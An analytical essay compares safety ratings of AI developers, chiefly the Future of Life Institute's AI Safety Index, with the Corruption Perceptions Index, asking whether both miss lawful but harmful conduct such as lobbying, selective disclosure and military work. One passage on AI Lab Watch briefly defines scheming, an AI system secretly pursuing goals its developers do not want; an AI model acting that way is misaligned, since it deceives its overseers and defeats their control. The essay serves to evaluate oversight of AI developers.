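# Do safety ratings of AI developers miss legal but harmful conduct, as the Corruption Perceptions Index misses the "corruption of the rich"?

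## The question and the terms needed to test it

Safety ratings of AI developers are published assessments of how carefully the companies that build the most capable AI systems manage those systems' dangers. Outside organisations compile the ratings, largely from documents the companies release, and summarise their findings as a grade. The ratings resemble the older Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), in which the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International scores countries every year by combining other bodies' surveys of experts and businesspeople. Critics of the CPI, including the political economist Yuen Yuen Ang (2024), argue that its single score per country makes rich countries look less corrupt than they are, because it captures bribery and theft better than lawful ways of buying privilege. Safety ratings could similarly make AI developers look more careful than they are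 by overlooking harmful conduct that is legal.

A case from July 2026 shows why somemight suspect that safety ratings miss legal but harmful conduct. Seven experts graded nine developers for the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came first with a C+. The same experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. Amnesty International counted at least 120 children among the dead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know how the military had used the model. Supplying Claude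 to the US military broke no law. Whether the strike itself was legal is a separate question, and the Pentagon was still investigating the strike in June. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, the journalist Nihal Krishan (2026) called this pairing of first place and criticism "the contradiction at the heart of" the Index.

Whether it is a contradiction depends on what the grade means. The C+ means that the reviewers compared evidence from before 3 June 2026 with fixed descriptions of good and bad practice and, on average, judged Anthropic's practices better than those of the other eight companies. It does not mean that Anthropic is safe, and the institute adds that even the strongest performers remain far from adequate. Nor does it mean that the reviewers approved of any particular thing Anthropic did. Military work was one of nine items under the heading Current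 Harms, where Anthropic got a B-, the best grade of the nine companies. The institute's scale for that heading describes a B as "serious harms well-controlled". The panel that gave the B- also complained of questionable military engagements, which a reader could not tell from the grade alone.

### What an index is

An index combines several measurements, called indicators, into a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) defines an indicator as a measure, in numbers or words, that derives from observed facts and can reveal relative positions. In a rating of AI developers, an indicator is one item the raters examine, such as a company's whistleblowing policy.

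Suppose an agency rates two invented developers, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 10 on three indicators. It groups the indicators into domains and gives each domain one grade. The testing domain has two indicators and the governance domain has one.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the results of its danger tests (testing) | 9 | 5 |
| Lets outsiders test models before release (testing) | 7 | 5 |
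| Protects employees who report dangers (governance) | 3 | 8 |
| Average of the three indicators | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Average of the two domains | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Alder scores higher if the agency averages the three indicators, but Birch scores higher if it averages within each domain first and then across the domains, because employee protection then makes up half of the total instead of a third. The companies' conduct is the same in both cases. The Future of Life Institute averages across six domains, so the grouping matters in its ratings too.

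This sort of arbitrariness is the main complaint of people who dislike indexes altogether. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single summary score captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators. The handbook does not settle the dispute, but two of the dangers it lists apply directly to safety ratings. A composite score may disguise serious failings in some dimensions, and it may lead to bad policy if its makers ignore whatever is difficult to measure.

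Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Birch has an 8 for protecting employees who report dangers. If the agency based the 8 on Birch's written policy, but Birch's managers punish employees who use it, then the 8 rates the policy fairly but is a poor measure of protection. The Future of Life Institute encountered this problem with Meta, whose whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks for quality while the company actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's separate indicator for a company's record in handling whistleblowers showed the gap between Meta's policy and its conduct.

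A rating is comparable when the same score means the same thing across companies, countries and years. The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two under Current Harms, one for major safety incidents and one for military use. The additions probably bring the Current Harms grade closer to measuring harm, but they also make it harder to compare with the grade from the winter before, since a company's grade could now change because the institute added indicators. Widening a rating to improve its validity can therefore make it less comparable.

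The institute's two-page summary says the Index is meant to make safety practices "visible and comparable", so that companies feel reputational pressure to improve. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the Index already affects discussions inside the companies. This kind of pressure applies only to conduct that somebody grades.

### Legal but harmful conduct

Legal but harmful conduct is conduct that breaks no law in force where it happens but plausibly raises risk or weakens oversight. Whether conduct is legal can depend on where and when it happens, even if the risk is the same. Illinois, for example, has passed a law, SB 315, that includes requirements for independent audits, so a developer that goes without one may act unlawfully there but lawfully somewhere else. "Plausibly" means that someone must be able to explain how the conduct would raise risk or weaken oversight, but need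 not show that it has already caused harm.

The conduct comes in three kinds. The first, legalised influence, covers lobbying, election money and hiring people from government. For example, a super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its aim was to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

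Selective disclosure is the legal practice of publishing what looks good and withholding what does not. Meta, for instance, has published a safety framework, a document on how it will handle dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that it leaves thresholds undisclosed. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company withholds something because of embarrassment, security or neglect, so the institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

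Industry-wide practices are those so common that companies no longer treat them as faults. For example, none of the nine developers ran human uplift trials for the flagship models in the summer 2026 edition. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. One reviewer called their absence "a big threat vector". Because all nine developers share this gap, it doesn't distinguish them from one another, but it can lower all their grades if the raters use a fixed standard.

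The word "harmful" is the weak point of the definition, because people disagree in good faith about what it covers. Election money is a clear example. Hashim and Irwin report that by October 2026, committees that favour AI safety had become major funders in the same campaigns in which Leading the Future was struggling. Someone who objects to Leading the Future because its donors want less regulation will think better of the safety committees' money. Someone who opposes all industry money in elections will ask where both sides' money came from, and may rate both lower.

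People disagree even more sharply about military work. Amodei maintains that the use of Claude in Iran followed Anthropic's rules because a human makes the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the Index, answers that the company's safeguards restrict uses rather than outcomes. "Even if Claude actually made a mistake there," she told Krishan, "it's not against the red lines." The US government, however, considered Anthropic's limits too strict. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

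Mistral, the French developer that came last, rejects the standard itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's argument that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models openly, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Mistral's last place gives it an obvious motive to object, but its argument still needs an answer. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

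Raters cannot stay neutral in this dispute, because choosing indicators already means taking a side. The chapter *Corruption rankings* argues that rankings such as the CPI direct attention towards public servants and away from businesses, because they have mostly scored states and seldom private companies. A rater can, however, state its standard, such as "we mark down spending that aims to weaken safety laws" or "we mark down political spending that a company does not disclose". These two standards would produce different grades, and a reader who knows which one the rater used can disagree with it and still use the result.

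### Three tests

The comparison with the CPI holds only if a rating meets three tests. It meets the omission test if it leaves out legal but harmful conduct. It meets the tilt test if the omission favors the strongest or best-ranked companies, which happens when they would have scored worse on that conduct than the companies below them. It meets the ranking test if including the conduct would change the companies' order.

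The example of Alder and Birch shows how the answers can differ. Birch leads Alder by 6.5 to 5.5 when the agency averages the two domains. Suppose the agency has so far ignored lobbying and now adds political conduct as a third domain of equal weight.

| New mark for political conduct | New total | What was wrong with the old rating |
|---|---|---|
| Birch 4, Alder 4 | Birch 5.7, Alder 5.0 | Omission |
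| Birch 4, Alder 5 | Birch 5.7, Alder 5.3 | Omission and tilt |
| Birch 2, Alder 7 | Birch 5.0, Alder 6.0 | Omission, tilt and a wrong ranking |

With equal marks, the old rating was incomplete but favoured neither company. Every index is incomplete in this way. For example, the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and that gap alone is not evidence of bias. When Birch lobbies a little more harmfully than Alder, the old rating overstated Birch's lead, but a customer who relied on it would still have chosen the better company. The agency named the wrong winner only with the last pair of marks. This is the charge against the CPI, that the countries at the top owe some of their lead to what the score leaves out.

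However, a change in the ranking proves little by itself. In the summer 2026 edition, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Almost any new indicator could swap them for reasons unrelated to power or wealth. The tilt test guards against mistaking such swaps for a pattern.

Tilt is also the hardest of the three to establish for AI developers. In the CPI, the strong countries and the well-ranked countries are largely the same rich countries. The overlap is looser among AI developers, since Meta is among the richest companies in the group and received only a D+. Tegmark told Krishan that he would not guess whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest". A rich company can buy influence and a flattering public record, but it can also pay for real safety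 teams, and a high grade for those teams does not distort the rating.

Anthropic's military work, which looked like a contradiction, does not pass the tests. The institute had an indicator for military use, so the conduct was not missing, although the previous edition, from the winter of 2025, had no such indicator. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had also sought defence partnerships. If that skewed the result, it did so against Anthropic, which still ranked first. The ranking is also fairly secure. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28, a lead of 0.38. The overall score is an average of six domains, so Anthropic's Current Harms grade would have had to drop by about 2.3 points, from a B- to below a D-, before OpenAI drew level. That assumes OpenAI would have lost nothing under the same treatment,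 although it agreed in February 2026 to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

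## How the Corruption Perceptions Index loses the "corruption of the rich"

The three tests are easier to apply to countries than to AI developers because critics of the CPI, which dates from 1995, have had three decades to gather evidence. That evidence supports a narrower criticism than the usual one. The CPI under-records lawful ways of buying privilege, which makes the United States and probably several other large, rich economies look less corrupt than they are. This does not seem to be true of the Nordic countries, which rank near the top of the CPI and also do well when researchers ask about legal influence.

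### How a country gets its score

The CPI draws on 13 outside ratings, by organisations such as the World Bank and the Economist Intelligence Unit, and runs from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025) describes the procedure.

The organisation first decides which ratings qualify. Each must compare countries on a common scale of at least four points, be repeated over time, and concern public-sector corruption or safeguards against it.

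One source may mark countries out of 6 and another out of 10, so Transparency International converts every rating to the same scale. It takes a country's rating, subtracts the average for that source in a baseline year, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the source spread the countries out. It then multiplies by 20 and adds 45, the spread and the average of the CPI in 2012:

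Converted score = 45 + 20 × (rating − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation

Suppose a source gives a country 8 out of 10, and the source's baseline average is 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The country is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so its converted score is 45 + (1.5 × 20) = 75. A country at the average would get 45, however good or bad that average was.

The last step is to take a simple average of a country's converted scores, provided it has at least three. If two other sources give our country 66 and 60, its CPI score is 67. A fourth source that rates only lobbying and gives the country 35 would lower the score to 59. If the country already had nine sources averaging 67, the same 35 would lower its score only to 64. A single source that examines legal influence therefore has little effect on the score of a country that many organisations rate.

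Transparency International publishes a margin of error with each score, and for our country with three sources it would be about six points either way. The margin reflects how much the sources' scores differ, so it will look reassuringly small if all the sources miss lobbying in the same way.

The same problem limits the best-known defence of the method, a 2017 audit by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to Valerio, in *What does the Corruption Perceptions Index tell us*, the audit concluded that the CPI "may be more reliable than each source taken separately". Averaging tends to cancel errors that differ from source to source, but not errors that the sources share, and they may well share some. The Center for Global Development's *Corrupting Perceptions* (2013) puts the correlations between the component surveys at 80 to 100 percent and attributes them to the similarity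 of the people who answer. Correlations would also be high if all the sources were simply right, so finding out whether they share errors requires looking at what the raters rate.

### Where legal influence drops out

The first reason the CPI misses some of the "corruption of the rich" is its scope. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* lists what the index does not cover, including tax fraud, money laundering, illicit financial flows, private-sector corruption and the lawyers, accountants and financial advisers who enable corruption. Valerio gives the example of Britain's Tier 1 investor visa, which offered wealthy foreigners a route into the country until February 2022. A government review found that a minority of its users were "potentially at high risk of having obtained wealth through corruption". If a foreign official steals public money at home and brings it to London,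 the CPI's scope includes the theft, which counts against the official's own country, but mostly excludes Britain's role in receiving the money.

The Financial Secrecy Index, a ranking of tax havens, is partly a response to this gap. In the same Center for Global Development article, one of the people who created it with the Tax Justice Network says they wanted to show that "some major drivers of corruption begin at home". The ranking supports the complaint about scope, but it covers secrecy and doesn't measure how much influence lobbying or election money buys.

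It is less obvious why the public-sector rule would exclude lobbying, since lobbyists target public officials. But corruption is usually defined as the abuse of public office for private gain, and Ang (2020) points out in *Unbundling Corruption* that most studies take this to mean illegal abuse. On that reading, a rater would have no reason to mark a country down when an official lawfully takes a job with a company she used to regulate.

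The questions themselves show how much survives. Seven of the 13 sources for the latest edition, as Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* describes them, are these:

| Source | Who answers | What they rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Business executives | Bribes for trade, utilities, taxes, contracts and court rulings; diversion of public funds | 116 countries |
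| IMD, a business school | Business executives | Whether "bribery and corruption" exist | 69 countries |
| S&P Global | In-house analysts | Risk that a business will face bribery or other corrupt practices | 207 countries |
| PRS Group, a risk consultancy | Its own staff | Patronage, favours, secret party funding, suspiciously close ties between politics and business | 141 countries |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung's governance indicators | Country experts | Safeguards against abuse of office, including party-finance and conflict-of-interest rules | 30 EU and OECD countries |
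| World Bank | Its own staff | Accountability, access to information, state capture | 77 countries eligible for its aid to the poorest |
| African Development Bank | Its own economists | Accountability, access to information, state capture | 54 African countries |

State capture, in which private interests shape a state's laws and policies to suit themselves, is very close to what critics say the CPI lacks. Transparency International lists it among the things the CPI covers, but only two of the index's sources, the World Bank and the African Development Bank, ask their raters about it by name. They do so for poor and African countries, as one of three equally weighted parts of a rating. No source requires raters to score the United States, Germany or Japan on state capture. The index's design is therefore uneven in a way that the published list of topics doesn't show.

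The CPI's sources do partly cover this kind of corruption in rich countries. PRS staff consider "suspiciously close ties between politics and business" in every country they rate, and Bertelsmann's experts consider party finance in rich democracies. V-Dem, a large academic project on democracy whose corruption measure also feeds the CPI, includes corruption aimed at influencing lawmaking. But much of the sources' wording points towards hidden or improper dealings. PRS, for instance, mentions *secret* party funding, which excludes a donation that a billionaire openly declares.

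Several sources also view corruption from the position of a company that might have to pay bribes. S&P's analysts estimate how much corruption threatens a company's ability to operate. That includes an official who demands a bribe to stamp an import licence, but not a legislator who writes a generous tax break for the company's industry, since the company has no reason to complain about her. Ang makes a similar point about surveys, in which firms will report harassment more readily than they will admit to buying influence. Her example is Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that paid $788 million in bribes across twelve countries. The bribes were illegal, but they show how profitable influence can be, since researchers estimated that they raised the company's profits by $2.4 billion.

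The index's sources depend less on business executives, and less on Westerners, than critics often claim. Ang writes in Project Syndicate that the sources rely heavily on Western business executives, but only three of the 13 sources for the 2025 edition are surveys of executives, and IMD's survey and the regional risk survey by the consultancy PERC both include local businesspeople.

PERC covers 16 countries and territories in Asia and the Pacific, plus the United States. Most of the remaining sources use economists, academics or professional analysts. Executives answer IMD's item, "Bribery and corruption: exist or do not exist", on a scale from 1 to 6, although Ang also describes it as a crude binary choice. The item's real weakness is that nobody tells them what to count as corruption. Executives who think of cash bribes will give the United States a better mark than those who think of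 campaign donations.

Transparency International says it uses perceptions because corruption "usually entails illegal and deliberately hidden activities". This is a good reason to ask people's opinions about bribes, but a weaker one for lobbying and election money, some of which lobbyists and donors have to declare.

### Four types of corruption

Ang's alternative begins by separating what the CPI adds together. She asks whether officials steal or trade favours, and whether they belong to the political elite or work further down. This gives four types:

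| | Ordinary officials | Political elites |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft** | **Petty theft:** a police officer extorts protection money from street vendors | **Grand theft:** a minister moves public funds into a private account |
| **Exchange** | **Speed money:** a business pays a clerk a small bribe to get a permit sooner | **Access money:** a company rewards powerful politicians for a contract, a bailout or a favourable rule |

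The first three are almost always illegal. Access money may be illegal, as with a kickback for a construction contract, or legal, as with campaign finance, lobbying and the "revolving door" through which people move between government and business. Ang (2025), *The Unbundled Corruption Index (UCI)*, compares access money to steroids. Access money can encourage investment, because businesses get something valuable for their payments, but it also distorts where that investment goes and builds up risks that become visible only in a crisis. Ang's main example is the American financial crisis of 2008, which followed years of lobbying by banks for looser rules. She acknowledges that lobbying was not the only cause, but the example shows how a country can have a lot of access money and still look healthy.

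Ang measured the four types with a survey in 2017 and 2018, the Unbundled Corruption Index (UCI). She recruited 125 academics, journalists, business leaders and professionals, at least four for each of 15 countries, who had long experience of the country they rated. About 45 percent were natives of that country, which was meant to reduce the influence of outsiders' prejudices.

Ang gave the experts short scenarios instead of abstract questions. In one, a businessperson pays the expenses of a powerful official's family and gains a monopoly on public construction projects. The experts rated how common each scenario was on a five-step scale from "never occurs" to "extremely common". They did not have to decide whether it was corrupt. This helps when people disagree about what the word means, and it could help raters of AI developers just as much. Ang combined the answers into a score from 0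 to 10 for each type of corruption, with 10 the worst, and added the four scores for a total out of 40.

### What the experts reported

The United States scored 6.9 on access money, above the 15-country average and worse than Thailand (6.5), South Korea (6.1) and Ghana (5.8). Access money made up the largest share of the total in all five high-income economies in the survey (the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), though this can be true even of a fairly clean country.

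The access money score mixes legal and illegal conduct. Individual scenarios separate the two better, and a comparison with China shows how much the mixture hides:

| Scenario, with average rating out of 5 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes flow through a top politician's network of family and associates | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Leading figures move between government and business, and no law forbids it | 4.4 | 3.3 |
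| Corporations use lobbyists who give policymakers perks but no cash bribes | 4.6 | 3.5 |

In the table, China has more of the illegal conduct and the United States more of the legal conduct, so someone who asked only about bribes would exaggerate the difference between them. The table does not show that the United States is more corrupt, because Ang found that China had higher levels of all four types overall.

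Ang then compared the scores with national income. Income accounted for 76 percent of the variation between countries in speed money, such as small bribes for permits, but only 31 percent of the variation in access money, which businesses use to buy privileges from politicians. Richer countries still tended to have less access money. The comparison covered only 15 countries, so one or two unusual cases could change the figures considerably.

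In her survey, Ang asked the experts to grade the country's corruption problem as a whole from 0 to 10, much as PERC does, before they saw any scenarios. The United States and Singapore looked cleaner on this single question than on the sum of the separate scores, while Nigeria and Ghana looked more corrupt. The same experts gave both sets of answers, so a difference between Western executives and local experts cannot explain the gap.

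Ang suggests that the experts overlooked legal influence until the scenarios reminded them of it. That is plausible, but they may also have thought of lobbying without a reminder and decided that it mattered less than embezzlement. The total gives each of the four types equal weight, whereas an expert who answers a single question can weigh them as they like. The comparison shows that the form of the question changes the result, but it can't show which form is right.

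### The three tests applied to countries

Some of the CPI's sources touch on legal influence, but few cover it directly. The sources whose questions mention state capture by name do not rate the rich democracies.

Ang's survey leaves a gap in the tilt test because it includes no Nordic or other Western European countries, which make up much of the top of the CPI. Kaufmann's older study, *Corruption, Governance and Security*, fills this gap. It used the World Economic Forum's 2004 survey of executives to build separate measures of legal and illegal corporate corruption. The legal measure included lawful political finance and the influence of powerful firms on policymakers. Its scores ran from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of firms that reported a satisfactory situation.

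The United States scored 30, Italy 35, France, Canada, Spain and Portugal about 40, and Japan 45. All of them scored below Chile, Botswana, Colombia and South Africa. But Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore scored in the mid to high 70s. Leaving out legal influence therefore makes some rich countries look much better and barely helps others. The name "corruption of the rich" is slightly misleading, because the problem seems to be much worse in the United States than in Norway.

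Kaufmann's result also weakens the idea that business respondents are the main problem. His respondents were executives answering a survey that the CPI uses, and they rated the United States very poorly when asked about legal influence. The questions that Transparency International now takes from the Forum's survey cover only bribes and diverted funds. The choice of question seems to matter at least as much as the choice of respondent.

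Executives in different countries may have different ideas of what is satisfactory, which could distort Kaufmann's league table. An American who expects a great deal of Congress might give a harsher answer than a Colombian who expects little of politicians. Ang's scenarios reduce this problem because everybody rates the same events, but her survey has far fewer respondents. The two studies have different weaknesses but agree about the United States, so their shared finding is more credible than it would be from either study alone.

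*Legal Corruption*, by Kaufmann and Vicente, offers an explanation of why legal corruption appears where it does. In its mathematical model, a political elite that faces no real accountability takes illegal gains. When the public can hold the elite to account but can still be deceived, the elite makes the effort to deceive it, and corruption takes a legal form. When the public cannot be deceived, there is no corruption. If the model is right, rising accountability could turn bribes into lawful favours before it ends corruption, and an index of bribery would record that change as an improvement. The paper's empirical test uses the same 2004 survey as Kaufmann's figures, so it should not count as separate confirmation of them.

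Among Ang's 15 countries, the United States was the second cleanest in the CPI for 2017, behind Singapore. In the UCI it was fifth, behind Singapore, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The change relative to Japan means little, because the CPI gave the United States 75 and Japan 73, as a table on the Global Anticorruption Blog shows. But South Korea scored only 54, and reversing the United States' 21-point lead is a much bigger change than the kind of swap that any new indicator might cause.

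Even so, the reversal does not prove that access money alone would reorder the CPI. Ang changed the respondents, the wording and the weights all at once, and any of these could have changed the United States' position. South Korea's better score on access money fits her explanation, but a proper test would add one well-designed rating of legal influence to the existing CPI and recalculate it for every country. Simple averaging might leave the order nearly unchanged, as in the example of the invented country with nine other sources.

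Other results count against a sweeping version of this criticism. The UCI and the CPI largely agree about the countries at the extremes, with Singapore the cleanest in both and Bangladesh and Nigeria among the worst. Richer countries do better on both indexes, with lower UCI totals and higher CPI scores. A link between wealth and a good score is not a defect in itself. The Global Anticorruption Blog compares it to infant mortality, which also falls as income rises, though no one concludes that the statistics are wrong. In the blog's analysis of 167 countries, income explained about half of the variation in the 2017 CPI. Kuwait scored 27 points lower than its income predicted, and Rwanda scored 30 points higher.

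Ang calls the UCI a pilot and its patterns only suggestive. Four experts are few for a country the size of Indonesia. The scenarios also measure how common a practice is, not how much harm it does. Lobbying with perks could be "extremely common" in a country yet rarely change a law. Visibility may also affect the ratings. American lobbyists have to register and most campaign donations are public, so experts on the United States can see practices that might go unnoticed elsewhere. The revolving-door scenario combines two claims, that people move between government and business and that no law forbids it, so an expert on a country with frequent moves and some restrictions would have trouble answering. Ang is working on a second version with more varieties of access money, which could help with some of these problems.

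The United States scored 64 in the 2025 CPI, published in February 2026, down 12 points over a decade, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Transparency International Release Latest Corruption Perceptions Index* (2026). It now ranks 29th of 182 countries, level with the Bahamas, as IBTimes UK's *US Posts Worst-Ever Corruption Score of 64* reports. Being rich does not guarantee a good score. Comparisons based on the 2017 CPI, when the United States scored 75, also do not describe its current ranking.

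### Is lawful influence corruption?

Even if Ang's experts are right about how common lobbying with perks is in the United States, a critic can deny that the CPI has missed any corruption. The objection, which Ang raises herself, is that lobbying is a legitimate and perhaps necessary part of democratic representation, since legislators need to hear from the people their laws affect. On this view, lobbying becomes corrupt only when it is excessive or serves a narrow interest at the public's expense, and in practice it is nearly impossible to say when that has happened.

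Political scientists call the underlying mistake "concept stretching", which means widening a term until it covers so many different things that it explains little. A hospital worker's demand for money to fetch a wheelchair and a trade association's argument against a regulation have different causes and effects, and a reform that stops one will do nothing about the other. If both count as "corruption", we learn very little from hearing that a country has a lot of it.

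This is a serious objection to the UCI total, which adds lobbying and embezzlement together, but a much weaker one to the four separate scores. Ang's purpose is to stop people treating unlike things as the same, and a reader who thinks lobbying is harmless can ignore that scenario and use the others. The CPI is more open to the objection than her separate scores are, because it combines petty bribes, nepotism and diverted funds into one number.

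Restricting the word "corruption" to illegal acts also creates a problem. Kaufmann points out that powerful interests help to shape the law, so they may help to decide which of their own practices are legal. If a country legalised large gifts to politicians, corruption would fall under that definition, although the gifts would continue and might grow. The *Curbing Corruption Report* (2019) also notes that there are laws against bribery but no internationally accepted legal definition of corruption. Ordinary usage is also broader than the law. According to *On square circles and honest graft*, most American campaign money is lawful and disclosed, yet solid majorities of Americans consider campaign finance profoundly corrupt.

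A narrower definition can meet part of the objection. Oguzhan Dincer and Michael Johnston surveyed reporters about corruption in the American states and produced separate ratings for the legal and illegal kinds. *Measuring Illegal and Legal Corruption in American States* defines corruption as illegal when an official gives someone a specific benefit in return for cash or gifts, and as legal when the return is political, such as a campaign contribution or an endorsement. Under this definition, a trade association that only argues its case is not corrupt, but a legislator who promises it a tax break in return for a donation is corrupt, whether or not the exchange can be prosecuted.

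The drawback is that reporters have to know about the bargain, and Dincer and Johnston include bargains that rest on an implicit understanding. A reporter may see the donation and the tax break without learning whether one was given in return for the other. Only 280 reporters answered their first survey, according to WHYY's *Pa., NJ rated corrupt by journalists in Harvard study*, and several states had just a few responses. The survey is better evidence that people can rate the two kinds of corruption separately than of which state is most corrupt.

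Transparency International has a simpler defence: it never claimed to measure everything. It states that the CPI covers perceptions of public-sector corruption, and it publishes a list of what is missing and directs readers to other research. This fairly answers the charge that it hides the gap. The bias remains, however, because a country's reputation depends on the score and few people who see the score will read the list.

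The companion measures do not fill the gap either, because they are mainly about bribes. The Global Corruption Barometer asks ordinary people about their experience of corruption, and Ang notes that its questions about paying bribes for public services capture speed money. *Exporting Corruption* examines how well countries fight bribery abroad. The Bribe Payers Index rated how likely companies from large economies were to pay bribes overseas, but Valerio says it last appeared in 2011. All three help find corruption that the CPI misses, and the last two direct attention to rich countries.

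Transparency International's commentary covers more than its score. *UK and US Fall to Record Lows in Corruption Perception Index* (Carroll, 2026) reports that the organization expressed concern about wealthy political donors when it released the 2025 edition. Readers cannot tell how much, if at all, those donors lowered the US score of 64 or the UK score. A separate score for legal influence would show this, but it would make the result harder to fit into a headline. Valerio, who wants better measures, concedes that an indicator covering every shade of corruption would be too unwieldy for public messaging.

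## What the ratings of AI developers set out to measure

The CPI misses much legal influence because most of its sources measure bribery and other abuses that people already call corruption. People who rate AI developers instead assess how closely a company follows good safety practice. The law requires little of that practice, so a company can obey every law and still get a poor grade. However, the ratings cover some kinds of legal conduct far better than others.

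### The main ratings

The AI Safety Index has the widest scope. The Future of Life Institute uses it to judge how responsibly the leading companies build and release their most advanced AI. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, divides its 37 indicators among six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | How a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too | C+ |
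| Current Harms | 9 | How models behave in safety tests, protection of users, past incidents, military work | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's written plan for managing severe risks | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers | B |
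| Information Sharing | 10 | What the company discloses, which pledges it signs, what it says about regulation | B+ |

No company got an overall grade above C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential Safety was the weakest domain, and six of the nine companies got an F in it.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. For example, one criterion is that a company define in advance how much risk it will accept, and all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on it. The Future of Life Institute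 notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so some of these figures may have changed.

In SaferAI's percentage ratings, Stelling and colleagues score what companies commit to in writing, and they acknowledge that these commitments may not reflect what companies do. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a report on an earlier round, says that 0 percent means the framework does not mention a principle and 100 percent means the company has implemented it in an exemplary way. "Implemented" is too strong a word for what SaferAI can see.

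AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covered more of what companies do. The two largest of its seven categories were risk assessment, at 27 percent of the score, and the prevention of scheming, at 21 percent. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 27 percent, Google DeepMind 21 percent and OpenAI 17 percent, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 5 percent or less. None of the categories was devoted to political conduct. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so its scores do not cover the companies' latest models.

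Other ratings have narrower aims. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, rates how much companies disclose about their models. Researchers have also scored how well companies keep voluntary pledges, such as those they made to the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A company can do well on both kinds of rating despite a harmful practice if it discloses the practice in full and never promised to avoid it.

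Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index, in SaferAI's study and on AI Lab Watch. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three ratings were independent, because they share material. For the Index, the Future of Life Institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, and used Stein-Perlman's list of safety papers in the Existential Safety domain. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but if SaferAI's criteria overlook something, the Index may well overlook it too, just as the CPI's sources may share errors that averaging cannot remove.

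### What the 37 indicators record

If the usual criticism of the CPI also applied to the AI Safety Index, the index would consist mostly of visible violations and surveys of insiders. To test this, the table below sorts the indicators by kind of evidence. Each indicator counts once, under the kind of evidence that most affects a company's result on it. Where companies' survey answers only fill gaps in their documents, the indicator counts under documents.

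| Main evidence | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents, policies and pledges | 27 | All 14 in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety; fine-tuning safeguards, watermarking and user privacy; company structure and two on whistleblowing policy; seven in Information Sharing |
| Test results | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Known incidents and reported conduct | 3 | Major safety incidents, military use, whistleblowing track record |
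| Political conduct | 2 | Engagement with AI safety regulation; endorsement of a statement on superintelligence |
| Company survey answers | 1 | Whether the company completed the institute's survey |

Some indicators could go in a different row. The superintelligence statement counts as political here because it calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but it could also count as a pledge. The indicator on reporting serious incidents covers both promises and past behaviour. Moving either indicator would change the number in the first row by only one.

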